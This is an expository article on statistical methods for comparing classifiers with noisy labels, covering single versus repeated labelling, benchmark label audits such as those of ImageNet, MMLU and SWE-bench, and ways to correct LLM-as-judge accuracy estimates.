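Teams often deal with noisy labels by paying for several per item and taking a majority vote. With a fixed budget, that leaves fewer items. Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don’t Label Twice*, proved that if the aim is to find the better of two binary classifiers, it is usually better to collect one label each for more items.

In the theorem's setup, a team can afford *k* labels. It chooses an odd number *m* of labels per item, so it can label *k*/*m* randomly drawn items. Randomly chosen annotators label each item, and each label is correct with probability *q*, which is above 50%. The team takes the majority label for each item and picks the classifier that agrees with more of these majority labels. According to the theorem, if the budget is large enough, the team is most likely to pick the better classifier if it collects one label per item.

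This follows from scoring each item +1 if its label supports only the better classifier, −1 if it supports only the worse one, and 0 if the classifiers agree. The average score over the set is the measured gap. Its expected value is the true margin times 2*q* − 1, which equals the earlier factor 1 − 2*n* because *n* = 1 − *q*.

When *q* = 0.8, the measured gap with single labels averages 0.6 times the true gap. A majority vote of three labels is correct with probability 3*q*² − 2*q*³ = 0.896, which raises the factor to 0.792. Voting therefore makes the expected measured gap 0.792/0.6 = 1.32 times as large.

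The same three labels could instead have gone to three different items. Tripling the number of items reduces the standard error by a factor of √3, about 1.73, which helps more than the gain of 1.32 from three votes per item. The gain from three votes is 1 + 2*q*(1 − *q*), which is at most 1.5, so it falls short of √3 however noisy the labels are. For labels that are 94% correct, as in the main example, it is only 1.11. Dorner and Hardt show that the gain from any odd number of votes *m* stays below √*m*.

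For A and B, with independent errors, labels that are 80% correct and a budget of 1,500, a normal approximation gives these results:

| | 1,500 papers, one label each | 500 papers, three labels each |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the final labels | 80% | 89.6% |
| Expected lead for A | 1.2 points | 1.6 points |
| Standard error of the lead | 0.7 points | 1.2 points |
| Chance that A comes first | about 95% | about 88% |

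Comparing expected gaps and standard errors in this way is suggestive, but it doesn't prove the theorem. With a large budget, picking the worse classifier is a rare event, and approximations can be poor for rare events. Dorner and Hardt therefore use Cramér's theorem, which gives the exact rate at which the probability of such an event shrinks as the sample grows. If an item has probability *x* of scoring +1, *y* of scoring −1 and *z* of scoring 0, the chance of a wrong choice after *N* items shrinks roughly like

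(2√(*xy*) + *z*)^*N*

In the example, with a large budget, each halving of the risk of choosing B takes about 740 extra labels if each label goes to a new paper, or about 1,260 if each new paper gets three labels.

The same method shows how many classifiers a validation set can compare. In one example, the set has 1,500 items with one label each, 75% of the labels are correct, the best classifier is 85% accurate, and its rivals are 75% accurate. The method then guarantees that the team can find the best of 17 classifiers with at most a 5% risk of error. Hoeffding's inequality, a more common tool, is too loose to guarantee this even for two classifiers.

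Dorner and Hardt conjecture that single labels are also best for small budgets, but they still had no proof when they revised the paper in April 2026. They calculated the probabilities for almost five billion combinations of accuracy, label quality and sample size, comparing single labels with three or eleven labels per item. Under their assumptions, single labels were never worse, apart from differences of about one part in a trillion that were probably rounding errors.

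### When to collect several labels

The theorem assumes that unlabelled items are free. If they are expensive, as medical scans might be, a team gets more from labelling each one several times. The same comparison of gap and standard error shows that, at *q* = 0.8, three labels per item are better than one once an item costs about 1.7 times as much as a label. If labels are 94% correct, an item has to cost more than seven times as much as a label.

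It also assumes that labels are at least as accurate on the items that only the better classifier gets right as on those that only the worse one gets right. That fails if the worse classifier has learned the label errors, for example because its developers trained it on part of the validation set. Suppose A and B never err on the same paper. On the 500 papers that only A gets right, each label has a 70% chance of being correct, and on the 300 that only B gets right, 94%. These are the expected leads on the full 10,000 papers:

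| Labels per paper | Expected lead |
|---|---|
| 1 | B by 64 papers |
| 3 | B by 10 papers |
| 5 | A by 38 papers |

With single labels, a larger set would make the team more certain of the wrong choice, whereas five votes per paper put A ahead. Voting works here because most annotators are right about each paper. Dorner and Hardt assume this too, and also that label quality doesn't vary much more among the papers that only the worse classifier gets right. Even when the first assumption failed, single labels did better in two-thirds of the combinations they tested.

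The proof covers only two categories and a fixed number of labels per item. Dorner and Hardt suggest that voting might do better with more categories, or if a team bought a third label only when the first two disagreed.

Another simulation seems to contradict the theorem. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) simulated comparisons between two models using datasets on subjects such as toxic comments and chatbot safety. They varied the total number of ratings from 100 to 50,000 and the number per item from 1 to 500. The smallest total that gave a reliable comparison almost always had more than ten ratings per item.

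The results differ mostly because the studies ask different questions. Several of Pandita and colleagues' measures compare the full range of a model's answers with the full range of human answers, and a single rating shows very little about how people are divided. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) summarise the results as showing that adding items generally helps more if the aim is to match the majority, while adding raters generally helps more if the aim is to capture the range of opinion. The simulated models also give as many answers per item as there are human ratings, and the accuracy measure uses each model's most common answer, so adding ratings makes that answer steadier. This doesn't happen with Dorner and Hardt's classifiers, which each give one fixed answer per item.

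Both approaches can underestimate how much data a team needs if the same people label many items, because an annotator's habits don't average out over the items they label. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) added such habits to the simulation and found that reliable comparisons required larger budgets and more raters. For one measure, the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100 on the chatbot data and from 9 to 20 on the toxic comments. A team that collects single labels should spread the items over many annotators, so that no one person's habits decide the result.

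Single labels also give a poor estimate of a classifier's accuracy. At *q* = 0.8, A scores 78.2% and B 77.0%, although their true accuracies are 97% and 95%. With three votes they would score 87.2% and 85.6%, still far too low. A hospital that needs to know whether a classifier misses one scan in 20 or one in 100 can't use either set of scores as they stand.

More labels won't remove systematic errors. Dorner and Hardt define the correct label as the one that a majority of the whole population of annotators would choose, so a mistake that most annotators make becomes the standard. They recommend starting with several labels for a small sample of items, and using the disagreements to improve the instructions and the choice of annotators before labelling the full set. This won't catch a mistake that all the annotators share.

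## Auditing and correcting benchmark labels

A team that suspects some of its labels are wrong can audit them by flagging items that look mislabelled, having people review those items, correcting or removing the wrong labels, and scoring the classifiers again. Flagging reduces the reviewing, so a team that checked only the most suspicious 10% of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images would review 5,000. But the choice of items to flag also affects which errors the team finds and whether the scores rise or fall.

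### Confident learning

Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, developed a way of flagging items that needs only the existing labels and a classifier that outputs probabilities. It works as follows:

1. Divide the items into, say, four parts. Train the classifier on three parts and have it predict the fourth, and repeat this for each part. Every item then has probabilities from a model that never saw its label.
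2. For each category, take the items that carry its label and average the probabilities that the classifier gives them for that category. This average is the category's threshold.
3. Count an item as truly belonging to a category if its probability for that category reaches the threshold. If it reaches several thresholds, choose the category with the highest probability. If it reaches none, leave the item out.
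4. Scale up the counts to match the number of items with each label. This gives an estimate of how many labels are wrong.
5. For each item, subtract the highest probability of any other category from the probability of the recorded label. Flag the items with the lowest results, up to the estimated number of errors.

Suppose a set has 1,000 papers, 200 of them labelled as members. The labelled members have an average membership probability of 0.70, and the labelled non-members have an average non-membership probability of 0.90. These are the two thresholds, and the counts might look like this:

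| Recorded label | Counted as members | Counted as non-members | Left out | Scaled estimate: members / non-members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member (200) | 120 | 30 | 50 | 160 / 40 |
| Non-member (800) | 28 | 532 | 240 | 40 / 760 |

The method could count 150 of the 200 papers labelled as members, and 20% of those 150 look like non-members. Applying that rate to all 200 gives an estimate of 40 wrong labels. Forty papers labelled as non-members look like members, so the method estimates 80 wrong labels in total and flags 80 papers.

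The thresholds account for a classifier being generally more confident about one category than another. If this classifier gives a labelled member a 0.80 probability of being a non-member, the label does not count as an error, because the classifier is usually more confident than that about non-members.

The method assumes that the chance of a label error depends only on the item's true category. Difficult items break this assumption, so some flags will be false alarms. The method also misses consistent errors, because a classifier that has learned the annotators' habitual mistakes agrees with the wrong labels. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) found that the method's flags for CIFAR-10 images did not closely match the errors that people recognise.

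### Ten benchmarks and their rankings

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller used confident learning to flag likely label errors in ten well-known image, text and audio test sets. Crowd workers checked the flagged items, or a sample of them for the two largest sets, and confirmed an average of 51% as errors. The estimated share of wrong labels averaged 3.3% and ranged from 0.15% for MNIST (handwritten digits) to 10.1% for QuickDraw (sketches).

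These estimates are minimums because they count no errors among the unflagged items. For ImageNet, experts later reviewed a flagged and an unflagged image from nearly every class. They found problems with 41% of the flagged labels and 16% of the unflagged ones. Since 89% of the images were unflagged, this raises the estimated error rate from 6% to about 20%, and most of the errors are among the unflagged images. More than half of the problem labels in that group belonged to images that two labels fitted equally well. If those don't count as errors, the overall rate is roughly 9%.

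Correcting or removing the confirmed errors barely changed the ranking of 34 ImageNet classifiers. But the ranking almost reversed on just the images for which the workers had agreed on a replacement label. NASNet, a large model, fell from first place with the original labels to 29th with the corrected ones, while the small ResNet-18 rose from last to first.

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller imitated a noisier benchmark by removing correctly labelled images at random, which raised the share of images with replacement labels from its initial 2.9%. When that share reached about 9%, ResNet-18 overtook ResNet-50 on the corrected labels. On CIFAR-10, an increase of about five percentage points was enough for the small VGG-11 to overtake VGG-19. The larger models stayed ahead on the original labels.

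The way the audit selected images may explain part of the reversal. A ResNet-50 supplied the probabilities for ImageNet, so the images with replacement labels are ones for which that model had predicted the replacement. This gave an advantage to classifiers that resemble it, and ResNet-50 itself rose from 20th to second. It doesn't explain why ResNet-18 did even better. The simulation also assumes that a noisier benchmark would have more errors of the same kind, but the errors that confident learning can't find may be different.

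### Tests that reject working code

In coding benchmarks, a wrong test is equivalent to a wrong label. SWE-bench gives a model a problem report from an open-source project and runs hidden tests on the model's fix. The tests come from the project's own fix, so they may require details missing from the report. In 2024, OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

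OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second audit. It covered the 138 tasks that OpenAI's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem they found. They judged 59.4% of the tasks to be flawed:

- For 35.5%, the tests insisted on one way of writing the fix. In one task, they import a function called "get_annotation". The task description doesn't mention that name, so a working fix that uses another name fails.
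- For 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description left out. One description covers a single bug, but its tests cover three.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous problems.

That makes about 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of the 500. The 59.4% is weak evidence of the flaw rate in the other 362 tasks, because o3 solved those reliably and the engineers did not audit them. Still, a model that failed the 82 flawed tasks and solved all the others would score 83.6%, only 2.7 points above the best score at the time, which left little room to measure progress.

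A model that passes a nearly impossible task may have seen the task or its solution in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 such tasks. In one case, its written reasoning mentioned release notes for a parameter that the tests required but the task description did not ask for. OpenAI concluded that all the leading models it examined had seen some of the tasks or solutions in training, and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro.

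OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew that recommendation after an audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. In one review, AI agents investigated each flagged task and a researcher made the final decision, finding 200 broken (27.4% of the benchmark). In a separate review, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%. Neither review covered the 445 unflagged tasks.

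A model can pass a task that is counted as broken. The best model passed 80.3% of the tasks, or about 587. The agents counted fewer broken tasks than the engineers did, but even by their count only 531 tasks were sound, so the model passed at least 56 broken ones. By the engineers' count, it passed at least 105. It may have guessed the missing details or been trained on the solutions, or the tests may have been too easy to pass.

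### Flaws that accept wrong answers

Overly strict tests lower scores, while weak tests raise them by letting incomplete fixes through. Weak tests are harder to find because nobody has an obvious reason to check a fix that passes. In the SWE-Bench Pro audit, the engineers named weak tests as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, while the reviewing agents did so in 4.1%.

To find weak tests, auditors have to examine the solutions that passed. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) cites EvalPlus, which generated many extra test inputs for HumanEval, an older coding benchmark. The extra inputs exposed wrong solutions that the original tests had accepted.

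Grading rules can also reject correct answers. Stanford HAI's *Squashing 'Fantastic Bugs'* (2025) gives the example of a benchmark that marked "5 dollars" and "$5.00" as wrong because the listed answer was "$5". In a yes-or-no classification task, a wrong label both rejects the right answer and accepts the wrong one.

### Audits of question-answering benchmarks

In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts check 100 randomly drawn questions from each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a general-knowledge test. The experts checked that each question was clear, that exactly one option was correct, and that the answer key listed that option. More than 9% of the sampled questions had an error. The estimate for the full test is lower, at 6.49%, because the subjects differ in size. Since the sample was random, this estimate also covers errors in questions where models'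 answers usually match the answer key.

Virology was the worst subject, with errors in 57 of its 100 questions. Llama 3.1 405B originally ranked 16th on virology, but tied for first with three other models on the 43 questions without errors. The change in rank is less dramatic than it sounds, because all ten models in the comparison scored between 86% and 93% on those questions, a difference of only three questions.

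In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) use the results of many models to flag questions that may be flawed. If a model's total score summarizes its ability well, models with higher totals should be more likely to answer any given question correctly. A question that strong models fail and weak models pass breaks this pattern, perhaps because its answer key is wrong. Across nine benchmarks, experts confirmed that up to 84% of the flagged questions were flawed.

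A sound question may also show this pattern if it tests a skill that the rest of the benchmark doesn't. The method can also miss a wrong answer key when strong models have learned to reproduce the error and weaker models haven't, because the question then looks excellent. Still, errors can change rankings substantially. Truong and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from last on the original version of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and second on a revised version.

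Humanity's Last Exam consists of 2,500 very difficult questions written by experts. The research organisation FutureHouse audited the biology and chemistry answers and found that about 29% were wrong or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), the organisers' paper, puts the rate at about 18% for biology, chemistry and health, or 25% if one dissenting reviewer is enough to count a question as wrong.

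In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed the whole exam, approving 668 questions unchanged, revising 1,143 and leaving 689 as uncertain. Some revisions changed only the worked explanation, which doesn't affect scores. The size of the score gains suggests that the revisions changed the wording or answer of about a quarter of the text-only questions.

The seven models in their results table scored 8 to 12 points higher after the revision, and none overtook another, but the gaps between them changed. DeepSeek-V3.2 trailed Qwen3-Max by 5.1 points before the revision and 1.8 after it. On the revised questions alone, GPT-5.2 moved from third place to first.

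### How audits can mislead

Label errors are concentrated among the items that good classifiers appear to get wrong, because a correct answer to a mislabelled item is marked wrong. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured this on ImageNet with a complete human relabelling. The labels were wrong for 11.1% of all images, but for 61% of the images on which all 66 classifiers in the main group were marked wrong.

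An auditor looking for errors should therefore start with the failures, but check other images too. By Guo's figures, the images that all 66 classifiers failed contain only about a fifth of ImageNet's wrong labels. The other wrong labels are on images where at least one classifier gave the same wrong answer as the label and was marked correct.

Checking labels only where a classifier disagrees with them can raise its score but never lower it. Suppose a classifier gets 60 of 1,000 papers wrong, 60 of the labels are also wrong, and the classifier and the label give the same wrong answer on 40 papers. The scoring program counts 40 errors, of which 20 are real mistakes and 20 are correct answers on mislabelled papers.

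| Labels used | Classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original labels | 96% |
| Labels corrected only where the classifier "failed" | 98% |
| All labels corrected | 94% |

The one-sided audit's 20 corrections are all right, but they move the score further from the truth. The audit can also distort a comparison, because a rival classifier loses credit for matching any of those 20 wrong labels, while the audited classifier keeps credit for the 40 wrong labels it matched.

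Guo found a similar difference on ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark of images that an earlier model could not classify. Accepting the corrected labels in addition to the original ones raised the best model's accuracy by 8.0 points, from 62.5% to 70.5%. On the 87% of images that contained an object from any ImageNet class, accepting only the corrected labels raised its accuracy by 1.0 point, from 64.3% to 65.3%. This stricter scoring changed 26% of the model's wrong answers to right and 13% of its right answers to wrong. Models in the top ten moved by at most two places under it.

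Some audits save time by checking only questions that models got wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), an evaluation of statistical reasoning, reviewed the answer key only for questions that at most one model had answered correctly. The review found two wrong keys, but it would have missed any that two or more models had matched.

Higher scores after an audit don't prove that the audit was accurate, because removing difficult but sound tasks also raises scores. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent to audit 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The agent reported major problems in 25.7% of the tasks. Removing the flagged tasks changed the rankings and raised average scores by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and by 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, a test of command-line work.

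On Terminal-Bench 2, the agent found 14 of 21 problems that the benchmark's maintainers fixed independently. Only 58% of its findings matched one of those fixes, although some of the others were real problems that the maintainers missed. Removing an equal number of similarly difficult tasks that reviewers had cleared would show how much of the gain came from making the benchmark easier.

Reviewers who see a model's answer may defer to it. In the ImageNet audit, crowd workers saw the algorithm's suggested label and chose it for 25% of the flagged images. Experts judging the same images chose it for 18% and more often said that neither label fitted. The workers may have deferred to the algorithm, but they also spent only 5 seconds per label, compared with the experts' 67, and may not have known a better answer. The experts who revised Humanity's Last Exam had models' answers as part of their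 evidence. If they sometimes deferred to those answers, part of the rise in scores reflects agreement among models.

Models that review labels also have weaknesses. On 140 images from another benchmark, Guo compared two language models with a person who had not seen any model's answer. The person found 14 wrong labels, and the two models agreed on only one of those. Models also differ in strictness. In *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026), one model confirmed 191 errors in a set of human preferences, but all three reviewing models agreed on only 38 of them.

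### A fairer audit

A team can avoid most of these biases by choosing the items and the rules before it sees how they affect the scores:

1. Write down what makes a label wrong.
2. Draw a random sample that covers the whole set, including items that every classifier got "right", and add the flagged items.
3. Shuffle the items together, and have at least two reviewers label each one without seeing the reference label or any classifier's answer.
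4. Settle disagreements, then correct every wrong label, whether the change helps or hurts a classifier.
5. Score all the classifiers again and publish both sets of scores.

Checking a random sample of unflagged papers shows roughly how many label errors the flags missed. Suppose a team flags 500 of 10,000 papers and finds 300 wrong labels among them. It also checks a random 200 of the 9,500 unflagged papers and finds 8 wrong labels, or 4%, which suggests about 380 among all the unflagged papers. The estimated total is 680 wrong labels, more than half of them in unflagged papers. This estimate is rough, because the 95% interval for the error rate in unflagged papers is about 1.7% to 7.7%, which puts the total between about 470 and 1,030.

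*Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) followed a similar plan for 508 questions that ask a model to write a database query. Blinded reviewers checked all 73 flagged questions, 40 of the 130 that an earlier examination had left unflagged, and 40 of the 305 that no model had failed. The auditors fixed their decision rule before anyone labelled a question. After weighting the three groups by size, they estimated that 17.5% of the questions had a defect, with an interval of 12.2% to 22.8%. Most of the uncertainty came from the 305 questions that no model had failed, so checking more of those would have improved the estimate most.

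Checking unflagged items matters less when the flags are accurate. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) uses models' response patterns to flag items, and found that 81% of flagged items were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of unflagged items. But a team can't know that its own flags are this accurate without checking some unflagged items.

Reviewers make mistakes too, so it helps to include some items whose correct labels are already known. In such a test, Guo's annotator missed 4 of 14 known errors but did not reject any correct labels. Two groups that carefully relabelled ImageNet agreed on whether the original label was right for only 86% of the images, so Guo reports the main results under both relabellings.

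The hardest decision is what to do with items that reviewers can't settle, such as the 689 uncertain exam questions or a paper that may contribute to decent work. Removing them leaves mostly clear cases, which favours classifiers that struggle with borderline ones. A team can instead keep the disputed items in a separate group and score the classifiers with each plausible label. If the same classifier scores highest whichever labels are used, the dispute doesn't affect the choice.

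## Estimating accuracy without fully trusted labels

Auditing a whole validation set takes reviewers whose answers everybody trusts, and they seldom have the time. They might check 200 items while a cheaper labeller, such as a language model, labels thousands. A team can use those 200 items as a calibration sample to estimate how often the cheaper labeller errs and correct its results on the other items. A team with no trusted labels can still learn something by comparing several imperfect labellers or classifiers with one another, but it has to make stronger assumptions.

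### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Suppose a language model acts as a judge and marks each of a classifier's answers as right or wrong. Sensitivity and specificity here describe the judge: how often it accepts right answers and rejects wrong ones. If the classifier's true accuracy is θ, then

share accepted = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (share accepted + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

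Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. If the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8 and accepts 70% of the answers, the classifier's accuracy is (0.70 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.50 / 0.70, or 71.4%.

The correction is small here because the judge's two kinds of error nearly cancel out. Of 1,000 answers, 714 are right and the judge rejects 71 of those, but it also accepts 57 of the 286 wrong ones. At other scores the same judge is much further off:

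| Share accepted by the judge | Corrected accuracy |
|---|---|
| 30% | 14.3% |
| 50% | 42.9% |
| 70% | 71.4% |
| 90% | 100% |

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) explain in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that an imperfect judge overestimates the accuracy of poor classifiers and underestimates that of good ones. For this judge, the switch from overestimating to underestimating comes at a true accuracy of 66.7%. If the judge accepted 95% of the answers, the formula would give an impossible accuracy of 107%. That can happen by chance or because the judge's error rates are different on this set.

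The denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is known as Youden's index, or *J*. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that accepts right and wrong answers equally often. The standard error of the corrected accuracy is

√[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − θ)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/*m*₀ + θ² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/*m*₁] / *J*

Here *n* is the number of answers the judge marked, *p* is the share it accepted, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the numbers of wrong and right answers in the calibration sample. With 1,000 marked answers and a calibration sample of 57 wrong and 143 right answers, the standard error is 3.9 points. Having the judge mark a million more answers would only reduce it to about 3.4, because most of the uncertainty comes from the calibration sample.

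### Prediction-powered inference

A second method, prediction-powered inference, estimates how far the judge's average is off without estimating its error rates. Suppose experts check a random 200 answers and find 146 right (73%), while the judge accepts 142 of the same 200 (71%), which is two points too low. If the judge accepts 70% of another 1,000 answers, the corrected estimate of accuracy is 72%.

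A later version, PPI++, adds a weight λ that determines how much the judge's verdicts count:

estimate = experts' share in the sample + λ × (judge's share on the other answers − judge's share in the sample)

The original method sets λ to 1. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that setting it to 1/*J* gives the Rogan-Gladen correction. The same data therefore yield four estimates:

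| Method | λ | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' labels alone | 0 | 73.0% | 3.2 points |
| PPI++ | 0.57 | 72.4% | 2.5 points |
| Original prediction-powered inference | 1 | 72.0% | 2.9 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | 1.44 | 71.6% | 3.9 points |

PPI++ uses the λ that gives the smallest standard error. Here, the Rogan-Gladen estimate is less precise than one made without the judge, even though the judge is fairly good.

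Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that with large samples Rogan-Gladen is never more precise than the original prediction-powered method. They also tested the methods on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two models' answers. They had two language models judge 414 to 494 comparisons for each of three pairs of models, and used people's votes on a random 10% for calibration. The judges were weak, with a *J* of 0.14 to 0.46. The 90% intervals for a model's win rate averaged 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan-Gladen and 27 to 30 with PPI++.

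Even the PPI++ intervals were no narrower than intervals from the human votes alone. The usual formula gives widths of about 24 to 26 points for 41 to 49 votes, so these judges added little. Using their verdicts uncorrected was worse, because in three of the six combinations of judge and model pair, the intervals missed the true win rate in all 1,000 random divisions of the data.

The advantage of Rogan-Gladen is that the calibration sample can contain a different share of right answers from the data being evaluated. Suppose the experts had checked 100 right and 100 wrong answers. The judge would accept about 90 of the right ones and 20 of the wrong ones, or 55% overall, five points above the true 50%. Prediction-powered inference would then lower the 70% to 65%, whereas Rogan-Gladen would still give 71.4%. Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan-Gladen for this reason. But it works only if the judge's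 error rates are the same on both sets, which they won't be if the calibration sample contains easier answers.

### Borrowing another model's calibration

A judge's error rates measured on one classifier or model may not hold for another. Fiedler tested this by comparing two language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test. The judge read each model's reasoning without the final answer and decided whether it led to the right option. Fiedler then used the test's answer key to identify the judge's errors.

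These are the results for the biology questions, with Mistral Large as the judge:

| Method | Gemma's estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | +4.8 points | |
| Judge's uncorrected verdicts | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, Qwen's calibration for both | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate calibrations | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate calibrations | +14.2 points | +9.0 to +19.5 |

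The judge accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's, so its verdicts put Qwen ahead even though Gemma was the better model. Correcting the verdicts with Qwen's calibration more than doubled this false lead. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead, and its confidence interval excluded the true value.

The damage depends on *J*. If the judge has the same error rates for both models, subtracting one model's score from the other's gives

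measured gap = *J* × true gap

The correction divides the measured gap by *J* to undo this shrinkage. But if the judge's error rates differ between the models, part of the measured gap comes from that difference, and the correction enlarges that part too.

Suppose two models are each right 70% of the time, and the judge accepts five percentage points fewer of A's right answers than of B's. A's score is 3.5 points lower than B's. If the sensitivity and specificity from B's calibration are 0.9 and 0.8, the correction divides 3.5 by 0.7 and gives B a five-point lead. If they are 0.6 and 0.5, it divides by 0.1 and gives B a 35-point lead. As the sum of sensitivity and specificity approaches 1, the false lead grows without limit. PPI++ with separate calibrations avoids this, because λ falls towards zero as *J* does and the estimate relies on the experts' labels instead.

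Fiedler recommends reporting *J* for each model and the difference between them, with intervals. However, an interval for the difference that includes zero doesn't prove that the models can safely share a calibration. On the mathematics questions, where the models were almost level, that interval included zero, but the shared calibration still gave Qwen an 8.9-point lead, with an interval that excluded a tie. Checking the difference also requires trusted labels for every model, which removes much of the saving from sharing.

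People who label papers before any classifier has seen them can't favour one model's style. However, correcting two classifiers' scores with the same label error rates can still mislead if one classifier shares more of the labellers' mistakes.

### The Dawid-Skene model

With no trusted labels, a team can estimate the labellers' error rates from the pattern of their answers. Dawid and Skene proposed the standard method in 1979. Jung and Lease (2012), in *Evaluating Classifiers Without Expert Labels*, apply it to classifiers, treating each as a labeller. It alternates between two estimates:

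1. Give every item a provisional label, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat those labels as correct, and calculate the prevalence and each labeller's sensitivity and specificity.
3. Use Bayes' rule with these figures to calculate the probability that each item is a member.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, using the probabilities in place of the provisional labels, until the figures stop changing.

Su's correction for a classifier's accuracy also alternates in this way, but it requires known labeller error rates, which Dawid and Skene's method estimates as well.

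The third step lets one good labeller outweigh two poor ones. Suppose 20% of papers are members, and three labellers have these estimated error rates:

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Label for this paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90% | 98% | Member |
| Y | 70% | 80% | Non-member |
| Z | 60% | 70% | Non-member |

A member would get this combination of labels with probability 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.108, and a non-member with probability 0.02 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.0112. With a prevalence of 20%, the probability that the paper is a member is (0.2 × 0.108) / (0.2 × 0.108 + 0.8 × 0.0112), or 71%. A majority vote would have labeled it a non-member. In the next round, the paper counts as 0.71 of a member and 0.29 of a non-member.

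Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the labellers' answers are independent of each other given the true label. The same answers would also be just as likely if members and non-members were swapped and every labeller were usually wrong, so the team has to assume that the labellers are better than chance.

### Counting unknowns

Whether the answers contain enough information to estimate accuracy depends on the number of labellers and populations. Each labeller or test has an unknown sensitivity and specificity, and each population has an unknown prevalence. Two tests give four possible combinations of answers, but only three of their proportions are independent, because the four add up to 100%. Three tests give eight combinations and seven independent proportions.

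| Design | Unknowns | Independent facts |
|---|---|---|
| Two tests, one population | 4 + 1 = 5 | 3 |
| Three tests, one population | 6 + 1 = 7 | 7 |
| Two tests, two populations | 4 + 2 = 6 | 3 + 3 = 6 |

With two tests in one population, many combinations of error rates fit the data equally well, and collecting more items of the same kind doesn't help. Adding a third test provides enough information to determine the error rates. Hui and Walter showed in 1980 that adding a second population with a different prevalence does too. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (Hanada and Futami, 2026) restates the two-population design as six equations and proves that they have a single solution if the tests are better than chance, conditionally independent and equally accurate in both populations.

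For someone comparing classifiers, the two populations can be two validation sets, and the method doesn't use their labels at all. Suppose classifiers A and B give these results:

| | Set 1 | Set 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A accepts | 34% | 62% |
| B accepts | 24% | 52% |
| Both accept | 16% | 44% |

If the classifiers' answers were unrelated, both would accept 0.34 × 0.24 = 8.16% of the papers in set 1. They actually both accept 16%, an excess of 7.84 points. In set 2 the excess is 11.76 points. Under conditional independence, the excess exists only because both classifiers respond to the true category, and it equals

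*J* for A × *J* for B × prevalence × (1 − prevalence)

Each classifier's acceptance rate also rises between the sets by its *J* times the difference in prevalence, *d*. Both rates rise by 28 points, so *J* for A × *J* for B × *d*² = 0.28² = 0.0784. Dividing the excesses by this figure removes the two *J*s:

- Set 1: prevalence × (1 − prevalence) = *d*²
- Set 2: prevalence × (1 − prevalence) = 1.5*d*²

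Prevalences of 20% and 60% satisfy both equations, because *d* is 0.4, 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Each *J* is therefore 0.28 / 0.4 = 0.7. So A has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%, and B has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%.

Several validation sets are therefore an advantage, but only if each classifier has the same error rates in all of them. Sampling bias can easily break this condition. Suppose set 2 has more borderline members, so that both classifiers' sensitivities are ten points lower there. Solving the same equations then gives:

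| | True value in set 1 | True value in set 2 | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 20% | 60% | 29% and 65% |
| A: sensitivity | 90% | 80% | 78% |
| A: specificity | 80% | 80% | 84% |
| B: sensitivity | 80% | 70% | 68% |
| B: specificity | 90% | 90% | 94% |

The estimated sensitivities are lower than the true ones in either set, so they aren't even averages of them. This problem can't be detected from the data, because solving for the six unknowns uses all six equations and leaves none to test the assumption. A third set would give nine equations for seven unknowns, and a poor fit could then indicate that error rates differ between sets.

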